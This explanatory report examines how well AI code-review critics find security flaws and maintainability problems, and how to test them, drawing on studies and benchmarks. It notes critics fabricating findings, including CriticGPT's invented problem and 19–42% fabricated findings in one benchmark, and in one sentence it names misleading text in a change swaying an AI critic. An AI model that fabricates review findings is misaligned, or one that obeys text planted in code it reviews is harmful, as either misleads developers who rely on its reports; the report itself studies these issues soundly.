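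CriticGPT attached its comment to the line with the check. The comment described two ways users could get around the check, symbolic links and similarly named folders, and recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths folder by folder, "or a more robust method". This finding is useful because a reviewer can go to that line and try both bypasses herself.

The suggested fix is incomplete. `commonpath` would stop the function from opening files in `/safedir_private`, but if the code still uses `abspath`, the function will still follow a symbolic link inside `/safedir` to a file outside it. The developer also needs to resolve links with `os.path.realpath` before comparing paths. If she pastes in the suggestion and marks the finding as resolved, the link flaw will remain but appear to be fixed. After a security fix, someone should repeat every attack that the finding mentioned.

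Other security findings are harder to check. One participant in the earlier study wrote encryption code that threw away the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. CriticGPT flagged this, and Perry and colleagues also count a missing tag as a weakness. CriticGPT flagged the name the code used to import its encryption library just as firmly. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this code describes an invented problem, but they don't identify which. It is probably the one about the name, but a reviewer who knew little about encryption could not easily tell.

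### Proving that code is vulnerable

Measuring how often a critic catches security flaws requires code with known flaws. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, tried to confirm flaws mathematically. They gave seven models 500 programming requests each, covering memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, encryption and the handling of outside input. Their analyser, COBALT, looked for suspicious patterns in the 3,500 resulting programs and passed those it could to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas.

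A common example is the C code `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for `n` whole numbers of 4 bytes each. If the computer calculates the size with 32 bits, the largest result it can represent is 4,294,967,295, and anything larger wraps around, starting again from zero. Z3 looks for a value of `n` for which the calculated `n` × 4 is smaller than `n`. It finds 1,073,741,825, for which the true answer is 4,294,967,300 and the wrapped answer is 4. The program would reserve room for one number and then write more than a billion, overwriting other data in memory.

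COBALT reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs, and Z3 proved 1,055 findings in this way. The other findings rest on patterns alone.

The proof applies only to the formula. It shows that the multiplication can go wrong under 32-bit arithmetic, but not that an outsider could choose `n`. Most computers today calculate memory sizes with 64 bits, where this multiplication gives the right answer. Blain and Noiseux partly address such doubts by attacking seven selected flaws with their own test programs, and six of the attacks worked. One extracted every record from a test database, and another recovered a password. The installed version of Python blocked the seventh attack.

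They also ran six widely used analysers on an earlier, smaller collection of 250 programs, which five models had written from 50 requests. COBALT had flagged 162 of these programs and proved flaws in 90.

- Semgrep and Bandit, which look for known bad patterns, flagged 19 of the 250 programs (7.6%).
- Cppcheck, Clang Static Analyzer and FlawFinder ran on the 87 C programs. FlawFinder flagged four of them, and the other two flagged none.
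- CodeQL, which traces how data moves through a program, ran on the 90 programs with proven flaws and flagged none.

(Blain and Noiseux give 7.6% as the combined figure for all six tools, but it comes from the two that ran on every program.) Together the tools flagged 2 of the 90 proven cases, both times for a risky text-copying function rather than the overflow.

This shows that a clean result from ordinary analysers is weak evidence that a program's memory arithmetic is safe. But the comparison is a poor basis for ranking the tools. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind COBALT, and COBALT itself produced the list of proven flaws, so it could not miss any of them. The other tools may also be designed not to report these flaws, since flagging every unguarded multiplication would produce too many warnings in most C projects.

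### Whether models know more when they review

Blain and Noiseux then gave 89 of the 90 proven-vulnerable programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o recognised 12 of 18 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19.

The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge to spot these flaws but don't apply it when they write. In another experiment that supports this, they repeated the 50 requests with instructions to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. The share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory flaws hardly changed, whereas a separate review of the same kind of code seemed to catch most of the flaws. A model may be better at answering one question about finished code than at keeping that question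 in mind while writing it. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own code for ordinary bugs, it also caught some mistakes from its first attempt.

Blain and Noiseux compare the 78.7% with the 55.8% from the larger study, but the two numbers measure different things. The 78.7% is the share of flawed programs that a model recognised, while the 55.8% is the share of all programs that had a flaw, from a different set of requests and partly different models.

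More seriously, every program in the review was vulnerable, and the prompt asked about vulnerabilities. A critic that called all code vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89, and one that called a random 79% of programs vulnerable would have scored about 70. Mistral's perfect score therefore doesn't show whether it can tell vulnerable code from safe code. Over-flagging is a realistic concern, since the models that Jin and Chen tested rejected large shares of correct code. Blain and Noiseux also don't describe checking whether the models named the proven flaw, so a model could have called a program vulnerable for some other reason.

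A better test would mix in repaired versions of the same programs. The 70 out of 89 would be strong evidence of skill if the critics called 5% of the repaired programs vulnerable, but nearly worthless if they called 70% vulnerable. The experiment also doesn't show how a general critic would do on a pull request, where it isn't told to focus on security and must also consider functional bugs and maintainability. I expect its recall on these flaws to be lower, at least with the same models.

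### Rare flaws and frequent alarms

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 changes, 2 of which contain a serious security flaw. It catches 80% of such flaws and raises a false alarm on 2% of the clean changes. On average it will produce

real alerts = 0.80 × 2 = 1.6

false alerts = 0.02 × 998 ≈ 20

Only about 7% of the tool's alerts are real. For an alert to be worth reporting, catching a real flaw must therefore save at least 13.5 times the work of checking the alert. If a check takes half an hour, that means saving about 7 hours of work.

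Many security flaws would cause enough trouble to easily justify checking the critic's alerts. If a leak of customer data would cause 200 hours of trouble, the team spends about 11 hours checking 21.6 alerts and avoids 320 hours of trouble. Even if each false alarm wastes another hour because somebody "fixes" safe code, checking is still worthwhile for flaws that would cause more than about 19 hours of trouble.

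The 200 hours is the weak point in this argument, because nobody may ever exploit the flaw. If only one such flaw in twenty leads to a leak, the expected loss is 10 hours. That still justifies a half-hour check, but not a check that also wastes an hour on each false alarm. A team should therefore tolerate many more false alarms on code that strangers can reach over the internet than on a script that three colleagues run by hand.

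Reducing false alarms changes the picture far more than finding the last few flaws:

| False alarms on clean changes | False alerts per 1,000 changes | Share of alerts that are real | Loss needed, in multiples of the cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 2% | 20 | 7.4% | 13.5 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 24% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 62% | 1.6 |

*Arithmetic for 2 flawed changes in 1,000 and 80% recall.*

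If the critic in the 2% row found every flaw instead of 80% of them, the share of its alerts that were real would rise only from 7% to 9%, and false alarms would still outnumber real ones ten to one.

A rate of two flaws per 1,000 changes is plausible. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security*, OpenAI reports that its critic Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes) in 30 days and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about 0.7 critical findings per 1,000 commits, or 9.5 including high-severity ones. The findings are not confirmed flaws, so the true rate could be lower, or higher if the critic misses many.

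Products can also be hard to compare because "false positive rate" has two meanings. In the arithmetic here, it is the share of clean changes that trigger an alarm, but companies often use it for the share of alarms that are false. The same critic would have a rate of 2% by the first definition and 93% by the second. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positive rates fell by more than 50% during the trial period, but it does not give the starting rate. A drop from 80% to 40% of findings would save reviewers far more work than a drop from 4% to 2%.

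### Confirmed findings on real software

The best current systems do much better than 7%, at least on the findings that they choose to report. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, collected published results on AI systems that look for vulnerabilities in real software. Theirs is a preprint, and AI agents did much of the searching and scoring, though two of the researchers reviewed each step of the resulting map. The main results include these:

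| System | Date | Who judged the findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit, an agent that audits code | May 2025 | the software's maintainers | 94% confirmed or fixed |
| XBOW, a commercial agent | June 2025 | companies that pay for vulnerability reports | 72% of 886 genuine |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | mostly independent security firms | 90.6% of 1,752 genuine |
| Big Sleep, from Google | to October 2026 | the software's maintainers | 82 of 87 fixed |

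*Results gathered by Lbath and colleagues.*

Google's figure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers fixed. This is a strict test, because people seldom repair a problem that doesn't exist. But the figure covers only 87 selected reports and doesn't show how many candidates Google discarded before reporting these.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the Mythos result, which is based on the largest sample. Anthropic had the model scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the severe ones by reproducing the problem and reassessing its severity. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but agreed with the model's severity rating for only 1,094.

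About 9.4% of the checked findings were false alarms, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had rated them. Overstating severity does some of the same harm as a false alarm, because it moves a minor problem to the front of the queue. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which 1,752 findings to check first, and the 90.6% share of real findings can't be extended to the nearly 17,000 that the model rated medium or low.

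Other tests had much worse results. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) ran specialised AI detectors and traditional analysers on large, recent projects. OpenAI's Codex judged a sample of 6,442 warnings, and some of its labels were also checked by hand. Most warnings from the traditional tools were false, and the AI detectors also had false-alarm rates high enough to limit their practical use. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found many false alarms and very low accuracy among the freely available models it tested. Some apparent successes couldn't be scored because the answer key didn't include those problems.

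Part of the gap comes from the models. Qwen2.5, one of the models in the second study, is several generations behind Mythos Preview. The studies also count different things. A detector can issue raw warnings without checking them, whereas the systems with high scores usually test a finding before reporting it, for example by building an input that triggers the flaw. Codex Security similarly tries to confirm its findings in an isolated copy of the software.

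Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows what happens without such a filter. According to Lbath and colleagues, only about 5% of the vulnerability reports it received in 2025 were valid. In 2026 curl's maintainer described a high volume of high-quality reports, most of them about flaws of low or medium severity.

### Flaws that critics miss, and findings that nobody fixes

These percentages all measure precision, so they don't count the flaws that the systems missed. Requiring a working demonstration probably increases the number of missed flaws, because a critic may find a real flaw but drop it when it can't build an input that triggers it.

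Comparing a critic with a different method can reveal some of what the critic misses. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) did this for ordinary bugs in 11 web applications. Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to calculate which values would make the program fail. The AI model that prepared the programs for this analysis also looked for bugs directly. It found 1,824, compared with 221 from symbolic execution, but it missed a third of those 221, mostly failures on unusual input values. Security flaws often depend on unusual values too, so I suspect that a team with sensitive code would gain more by adding a solver or a similar tool than by running the same critic again.

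People also miss many flaws, some of them for a decade or more. Among flaws whose code can be dated from public records, Lbath and colleagues found that severe ones at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. The timing suggests that AI tools helped to find them, but few records name the tool used, so how much of the increase is due to AI is unknown.

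Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 25% of the Anthropic findings that an outside firm had checked first, and 5% of those Anthropic sent them directly. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, Lbath and colleagues report that three companies shipped many times more fixes than before after scanning their own code. Differences in the projects and flaws could explain some of this gap. A critic that reviews pull requests has a similar advantage, because its findings reach the author while she still remembers the code and before any user depends on it.

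Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents should approve most changes without a human. He says human reviewers are especially overloaded in areas such as security. He concedes that a critic from the same model family as the generator may share its blind spots. As one remedy, he proposes requiring several independent critics to agree before a change merges.

When flaws are rare, a second critic adds many false alarms for each extra flaw it catches. If the earlier example had a second critic with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes, the two would together catch 1.92 of the 2 flaws instead of 1.6, but they would stop about 40 clean changes instead of 20. The second critic's extra alerts would be worth checking only if the loss from a missed flaw were at least 62 times the cost of a check, compared with 13.5 times for the first. If the two critics miss the same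 flaws, the loss would have to be even larger. A second critic could make sense for code that handles passwords, but not for most changes.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes. He also warns that misleading text inside a change can sway the AI critic reviewing it, a problem no defence fully solves.

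## Finding maintainability problems

A critic can often confirm a suspected security flaw by building an input that triggers it. It can't confirm a maintainability problem this way, because no test fails, and a developer who later struggles with the code may never trace the difficulty back to its approval. Developers also disagree about what counts as a problem. A team may accept a shortcut in a script that it will delete next month and reject the same shortcut in a library that thousands of programs use. Yet about three quarters of the issues that human reviewers raise concern maintainability, so a critic that can't judge them leaves out most of what a review normally covers.

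### A delivery rule in two places

Suppose a shop's program already contains this function, which makes delivery free for orders of 50 euros or more:

```python
def delivery_fee(order):
    return 0 if order.total >= 50 else 4.95
```

Someone asks an AI agent to mention the delivery cost in the confirmation email. The agent submits a pull request that adds a function to another file:

```python
def delivery_line(order):
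    if order.total < 50:
        return "Delivery: 4.95"
    return "Delivery: free"
```

The reviewer sees four short, readable lines that give the right answer for every order. The diff doesn't include `delivery_fee`, so unless she remembers it, she has no reason to suspect that the program now contains the rule twice.

A year later the shop raises the threshold to 60. A developer changes `delivery_fee`, runs the tests and merges. From then on, a customer who spends 55 euros pays 4.95 for delivery and gets an email that promises free delivery. Somebody has to notice the complaints, work out which function is wrong, fix it and refund the customers.

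A useful finding on the original pull request would be something like "`delivery_line` repeats the threshold and the fee from `delivery_fee`, so emails will be wrong if either changes. Call `delivery_fee` here instead." The reviewer can check that in a minute. A vaguer comment, such as "Consider avoiding hard-coded values", would also be true, but she would have to find the other function herself.

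Whether the duplicate is worth fixing depends partly on how likely the rule is to change. If there is a 30% chance that it will change, a 50% chance that the developer will then miss the copy, and 6 hours of work to clear up the result, leaving the duplicate adds an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.9 hours of work. That easily justifies ten minutes of checking and fixing. But if the shop will replace its email system next month, the chance of a change before then may be 2%, and the expected extra work falls to under 4 minutes.

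A critic can also mistake two separate rules for duplicates. Suppose customers earn loyalty points on orders of 50 euros or more. This looks like the same rule as the one for delivery, but the shop may want to change one threshold and keep the other. If a developer merged the two rules on a critic's advice, the next change to the delivery threshold would also change the loyalty scheme.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found signs that AI agents repeat existing code more than people do. They studied 617 pull requests to one Python project, crewAI. A model converted each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes got similar lists even if their code differed. They scored each pull request by the closest match between any new function and any existing one. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. But the difference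 came mostly from scores between 0.3 and 0.8, and functions in that range may be similar without one repeating the other.

They also found that reviewers' comments on AI-written pull requests were slightly more neutral or cheerful than comments on human-written ones, and they infer that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less careful. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer can politely ask for duplicate code to be removed, and the researchers didn't check whether the comments mentioned duplication.

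### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Maintainers may reject code that passes its tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. After adjusting the AI results for this, METR still concluded that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

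Some of the maintainers' objections were to wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. Others were that the patch broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, so the half they rejected doesn't measure maintainability alone. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

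The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch. The maintainers also had no linters (programs that check code against fixed rules of style and structure) and no automatic test runs. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. METR doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards, and it thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems. A critic that raised the same objections before a maintainer saw the patch might help too, but METR didn't test one.

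Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged, so no critic could match every maintainer's verdict. On average, the maintainers rated these patches about 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was over small details.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, looked instead at specific rules that reviewers had laid down in earlier discussions. One rule in Django says that the `lock()` function should catch only the error `BlockingIOError`, because catching the broader class `OSError` would break compatibility with existing programs. An agent's patch caught the broader class anyway. Across seven combinations of agent and model, at least 36% of each one's patches broke one or more applicable rules. Whether a patch passed the tests was almost no help in predicting whether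 it followed the rules. (The researchers also conclude that fewer than half of the issues the agents solved met every rule, but their totals seem to count patches to which no rule applied as violations.)

A merge doesn't prove that a change is good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that AI agents wrote to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload. Scoring a critic against merge decisions therefore also rewards it for repeating the maintainers' mistakes.

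### What ChatGPT and human reviewers ask for

In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) compared the improvements that people and an AI critic request on the same code. They read 739 comments by human reviewers on 240 pull requests to Java and Python projects. After they excluded comments that didn't request anything, such as thanks, 447 comments on 179 pull requests remained. ChatGPT, running GPT-4 Turbo, then reviewed the files those comments concerned, along with the changes to each file.

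ChatGPT made the same recommendation as the human reviewer in 45 of the 447 cases (10%). The share rises to 23% when it includes cases where ChatGPT noticed the same problem but was vague or proposed a different solution. ChatGPT matched 8% of the 266 human comments that asked for restructuring, renaming or other changes that don't affect behaviour.

ChatGPT missed some problems that could be spotted without knowing the wider project. In Apache Flink, a developer had changed a constant's type from `Time` to `Duration` but left the word TIME in its name. The reviewer asked for a new name, but ChatGPT raised no objection to the code. The researchers later asked ChatGPT specifically about several kinds of problem it had always missed, including functions that needed renaming. It answered "ok" every time.

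ChatGPT did worse with more context. When the prompt also included the pull request's description, all changed files and the files they import, the share of exact matches fell from 10% to 4%, and the share of pull requests in which ChatGPT found nothing wrong rose from 4% to 56%. Kumar saw a similar decline. Neither ChatGPT nor his critics could search for what they needed.

The 10% is a poor estimate of how many maintainability problems a current critic would find. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and the human comments aren't a complete list of the problems in the code. ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the reviewers had said. The researchers judged a random sample of 292:

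| Judgment | Comments |
|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 (39%) |
| Too general to act on | 86 (29%) |
| Not meaningful | 68 (23%) |
| The researchers couldn't tell | 23 (8%) |

*ChatGPT's additional comments, from Crupi and colleagues.*

If the sample is typical, ChatGPT made about 470 worthwhile suggestions that the reviewers hadn't, slightly more than the 447 that the reviewers made. Not all of ChatGPT's suggestions concerned maintainability. In one, ChatGPT pointed out an ordinary bug that the reviewers had missed, in which a program shortened a list of failed website domains and then stored the result under the name of the list of renewed domains. The judges didn't work on these projects, so a maintainer might have dismissed some suggestions that the judges counted as meaningful.

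Crupi and colleagues conclude that a critic is useful as a check on top of human review but won't save time, because someone still has to do the original review and then go through the critic's comments.

### Which suggestions developers adopt

The same contrast appears in a much larger set of reviews that includes newer critics. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. A language model sorted the comments by purpose, and its labels agreed closely with one researcher's on a sample.

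Over 95% of the critics' comments either proposed an improvement to the code's clarity, style or structure or reported a defect. About half of human reviewers' comments also proposed improvements, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were questions about context or intent, such as why the author had removed something. Another 4% to 6% shared knowledge about the project. Questions about context or intent can uncover maintainability problems that reading the code would not reveal, such as the author not knowing about an existing function.

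Improvements were the most common kind of comment for six of the seven critics that the researchers examined separately. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that three quarters of CodeRabbit's comments concern function, but the two teams used different categories and probably distinguished defects from improvements differently. For the seventh critic, Cursor's, 99% of comments reported defects, so a team that wants help with maintainability should check which kinds of problems its critic reports.

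Reviewers on GitHub can attach replacement code to a comment, which the author can accept with a click. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions of this kind from AI critics and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people. That amounts to about 14,600 adopted suggestions from critics and 14,500 from people, but developers rejected or ignored about 73,000 suggestions from critics and only 11,000 from people.

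Several things besides quality could explain the gap between these rates. An author has more reason to accept a suggestion from a colleague who can hold up the merge than from a critic that can't. The counts also leave out suggestions that pointed out a real problem the developer then fixed another way. These made up 24.0% of a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received replies. In 28.7% of the sample, the suggested code was wrong, for example because it would break the build, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary or someone had already dealt with the problem.

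Zhong and colleagues also measured 111 properties of the code before and after each adopted suggestion. Nine of them changed by significantly different amounts for critics and people, including these:

| Average change per adopted suggestion | From people | From critics |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +0.087 | +0.241 |
| Executable statements | +0.033 | +0.093 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | −0.063 | +0.044 |

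Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a piece of code, so each added `if` raises it by one. On average, four adopted AI suggestions add about one line of code and about 23 add one decision, such as an `if`, while 16 human suggestions remove one decision.

These differences are small and don't prove that critics make code harder to maintain. If a critic points out that `total / len(orders)` fails on a day without orders, the fix adds a branch but improves the code. Critics may also comment on different projects or larger pull requests than people do, and the researchers didn't adjust for that. Adopted suggestions from one critic, Greptile, were associated with a drop in complexity of almost one per suggestion, so using a critic doesn't have to increase complexity. Still, a reviewer could reasonably ask of each AI suggestion whether less code would achieve the same result.

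### Conventions, past decisions and plans

To judge the delivery rule, a critic has to know things about this particular shop's program.

Some of that knowledge is about conventions. Developers adopted 75.8% of human reviewers' suggestions that came with an explanation of a project convention, such as a recently renamed class. This was the highest rate for any kind of comment. Critics made hardly any such suggestions. Zhong and colleagues recommend building critics that can look up a project's conventions, and suggest research on whether giving critics earlier review decisions would make their suggestions more accurate.

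A record of earlier decisions can keep a project from repeating a mistake. Django had a bug that produced duplicate results from a database. Maintainers quickly accepted a patch that added a call to `distinct()` because it passed the tests, but later reversed it because it failed with the PostgreSQL database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different fix. When Yu and colleagues gave the same issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, its patch also used `distinct()` and passed the tests. A critic that had read the old discussion could have pointed out that maintainers had already reversed this fix.

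Yu and colleagues built the parts of such a critic. A language model reads a project's old review discussions, picks out each suggestion about design, and checks whether the author adopted it. It then combines suggestions about the same problem into one rule and states when the rule applies. Three language models vote on whether a new patch follows each rule. Their verdicts agreed with human experts' verdicts in 80.8% of the sampled cases.

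This is promising, but a live critic would have a harder job. Two people checked every match between a rule and an issue and threw out 27% of them, so an unsupervised critic would often apply rules that were irrelevant or too vague. Some of the rules also came from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, and no such review would exist yet for new work. Teams sometimes change their minds too, and a critic that enforces an outdated rule will raise a false alarm even if it quotes the original decision accurately.

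Giving the rules to the generator instead of a critic left many violations in place when Yu and colleagues tested it. They gave agents the rules and asked them to revise their patches. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that broke a rule fell from 37% to 31%. No model got below 30%, and all but one passed fewer tests after revising.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang et al., 2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models. It built 303 repair tasks around requirements from real review comments, such as keeping a public interface compatible with older programs. One set of tests checked the repair and another checked the requirement. When the requirement wasn't stated, 54.6% of GPT-5.5's working repairs satisfied it anyway. When it was stated, 70.5% did. About three in ten still violated it, and a critic given the same requirement could look for these violations.

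A team's plans are the hardest knowledge to give a critic, because teams seldom write them down next to the code. The developer who told CodeRabbit that a function was only a prototype did so only after the critic had flagged it. A short file listing which parts of a program the team will soon replace, and which ones other teams depend on, might prevent many such comments, though none of these experiments tried it.

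### The case for linters and code owners

Many developers would say that a critic is the wrong tool for this job, because a linter already enforces a project's rules consistently and the team argues about each rule only once, when it adopts it. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a review of writing on AI-assisted development, found that the tool mentioned most often for spotting early signs of trouble, such as duplicated code, was SonarQube, a conventional analyser that predates AI-written code. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) reports that many AI patches that pass their unit tests still fail a project's wider automatic checks because of style or hidden regressions. If those checks had been running, some of the code that METR's maintainers disliked might never have reached them.

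According to this argument, the person who owns the code is the best judge of everything a linter can't express. She knows the code's history and likely future, and she will have to deal with the consequences of a bad decision. The high adoption rate for human suggestions that draw on project knowledge supports this.

The argument is strong for formatting, naming patterns and overlong functions, where it makes little sense for a language model to repeat a linter's work. It is weaker for the delivery rule. A linter might flag the bare number 50, along with hundreds of harmless numbers elsewhere, but it wouldn't connect the two functions. Huang and colleagues expect AI agents to often write code that does the same thing as other code in different words. They note that existing tools for finding duplicates mostly compare files or keywords and tend to miss such code.

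Owners have limits too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that AI-written changes give them more reviewing work, which tires them and leads to shallow or missed reviews and more problems later. Some had noticed more small regressions, and one described how a model copies a poor pattern because it already exists in the code. These are perceptions rather than measurements of the code, but they are a reason to doubt that a tired owner will remember `delivery_fee`. Of the developers, 62% agreed and 19% disagreed that their review conversations had become less of an opportunity for mentoring. If critics take over more of the commenting, fewer people may gain the knowledge that makes owners good judges.

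Some of what owners know can become automatic checks. The second set of tests in *SWE-Gate* enforces some review requirements exactly, mostly ones about error handling, data formats and compatibility. The researchers had to discard requests about naming, formatting and documentation, along with anything too vague to test. Yu and colleagues suggest having language models help write static checkers for design rules. If a critic keeps reporting the same broken convention, a team could ask the critic to draft a linter rule, which an owner would need to review only once.

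## Testing a critic before and after it goes into use

Published scores for critics come from tests on other people's code, often with models that are no longer the best, so a team choosing a critic can learn more from its own tests. Tests run before the critic goes into use take little effort and don't affect anyone's work, but they measure only what the critic finds. The team needs months of real pull requests to learn whether people merge fewer defects when they use the critic.

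### Planted bugs

In the simplest test, someone copies a few dozen changes that the team has already merged, inserts one defect into each copy, and has the critic review them. The team knows every planted bug, so it can calculate recall exactly. If the critic finds 18 of 30, its recall on those bugs is 60%, but its recall on similar bugs is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%. If it finds 60 of 100, the interval narrows to 50% to 69%. A small test is therefore enough to rule out a bad critic but not to rank two decent ones.

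The critic should review the unaltered versions too. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI critics on chip-design code, reports that the critics rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. It recommends measuring both kinds of error on matched items, and calls false rejection the failure most likely to make a critic unusable. A person has to check the critic's findings on the unaltered versions, because merged code also contains natural bugs.

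Planted bugs can make a critic look better than it is. In the chip-design test, artificial bugs concealed the critics' misses, so the researchers advise using real defects where possible. Claude may also find its own invented errors more easily than natural ones, which was the weakness in Song's experiments. A team can make planted bugs more natural by taking defects from its own past incidents and recreating them in other parts of the code.

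A critic's recall also depends on the mix of defects planted in the test. Suppose a critic finds 90% of functional bugs and 20% of maintainability problems. Its recall will be 76% if the test has four functional bugs for every maintainability problem, and 34% if the ratio is reversed. The team should therefore report recall separately for each kind of defect.

### Replaying old changes

A replay tests the critic on natural bugs. The team picks old changes that turned out to contain a defect, shows the critic each change as it looked when it was reviewed, and checks whether the critic reports the defect that somebody later fixed.

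The Linux kernel is well suited to testing a critic on past bugs because developers label a bug fix with the earlier change that introduced the bug. According to Paf, an LWN reader, the developers of the AI critic Sashiko ran it on such changes and it caught about 50% of the bugs. All of the bugs had got past human review and were important enough for someone to fix later. The 50% is therefore an estimate of the share of human-missed bugs that the critic would catch, which a test with planted bugs can't provide. However, the figure comes from a reader's summary of the developers' own test, and nobody knows whether the people who wrote the changes would have acted on the findings.

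A replay also leaves out any defect that nobody has fixed yet, such as a tax rate pasted into nine files that still have the same value. The 50% doesn't cover the critic's other comments either, so a team should have someone judge a random sample of the findings that don't match a known fix. Some of those will be real bugs that are still in the code.

The critic may also have the answer already. If it can read the project's current version history, it can look up the fix, so the team has to cut the history off at the date of the change and block internet access. Fixes the model memorized in training are harder to remove. A team can test for them as Shen and colleagues did, by asking the model to write the official fix from the issue text alone. When they repeated the test, 9 of 67 issues moved to a different group, so one run per bug isn't enough.

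Remembering the fixes didn't make Opus a better critic in one study, but it could easily help in a replay, because a model that remembers the fix also knows where the bug was. The safest replay uses private code, or bugs developers fixed after the model's training data ended. If a critic finds 60% of the older bugs and 30% of the newer ones, the 30% is the better guide to its performance on new pull requests.

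### Public benchmarks and their answer keys

Benchmarks let a team compare critics without running them, but each one defines a correct finding in its own way.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a public replay test in *CR-Bench*. They started from the bug fixes in SWE-bench and traced the lines each fix replaced back to the pull request that introduced them. They kept a bug only if all those lines came from one pull request and a model judged that a careful reviewer could have caught it. This left 584 of 2,294 bugs, including 174 from the human-checked part of SWE-bench. A critic's finding counts as a hit if it identifies the one known bug in the pull request.

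In the first version, published in March, precision was 3% to 5%. GPT-5.2, reviewing in a single pass, found 27% of the bugs with a precision of 3.6%, which works out to about 7.6 comments per pull request. Even a perfect critic that wrote that many comments would have a precision of 13%, because only one comment per pull request could match the answer key. A model that judged whether the comments were useful at all rated 84% of them useful.

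The second version, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), reports the share of known bugs a critic finds and the share of its comments that are useful, and no longer reports precision. The best critics, which used GPT-5.2 or GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial critic from Google, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that only surveyed its developers about the comments could easily keep using such a critic without noticing how many bugs it missed.

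The usefulness figures depend heavily on the judge. In March, having GPT-5.2 revise its review raised recall to 33% but cut the share of useful comments from 84% to 66%. In November, revising raised both numbers for every model. The reversal may be due to a change in judging, from one model in March to three in November. Human judges wouldn't easily settle the question either, since pairs of human experts agreed only 48% to 75% of the time in a check on 60 comments.

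If a test scores critics against human review comments, as Kumar's SWE-PRBench does, a critic that found every bug the reviewers missed but none they caught would have a recall of zero. Kumar partly allows for this by sorting findings that match no reviewer comment into plausible and fabricated ones. A critic loses points if plausible findings exceed 70% of its output. Between 19% and 42% of findings were fabricated, depending on the model.

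The model-written comments in AACR-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, fill some of the gaps in the answer key but may favour critics that resemble the models that wrote them. GitHub's ReviewBench (2026) counts a finding as correct if it names the same underlying issue as the key. Shen and colleagues applied that rule to 205 rejections of wrong patches by their Claude critics. Of these, 146 named the defect in the key, 23 named part of it and 36 named something else. When a model checked whether 27 of the rejections named any real defect, it found that 24 did, including 5 that had been counted as naming something else.

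An incomplete key distorts both of the usual numbers. Suppose a pull request has 10 real defects, the key lists 6 of them, and the critic reports 8 findings, of which 4 are in the key, 2 are real but missing from it, and 2 are false:

| | Against the key | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4 / 8 = 50% | 6 / 8 = 75% |
| Recall | 4 / 6 = 67% | 6 / 10 = 60% |

The better critics become at finding what the key's authors missed, the more this penalises them.

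*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) examines how incomplete such keys are. Teams had reviewed the same 50 pull requests several times, and each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign that the issues were running out. The key lists 136 issues for those pull requests. It omits another 41 concerns that were each raised by at least three independent critics, though some of these may be shared mistakes.

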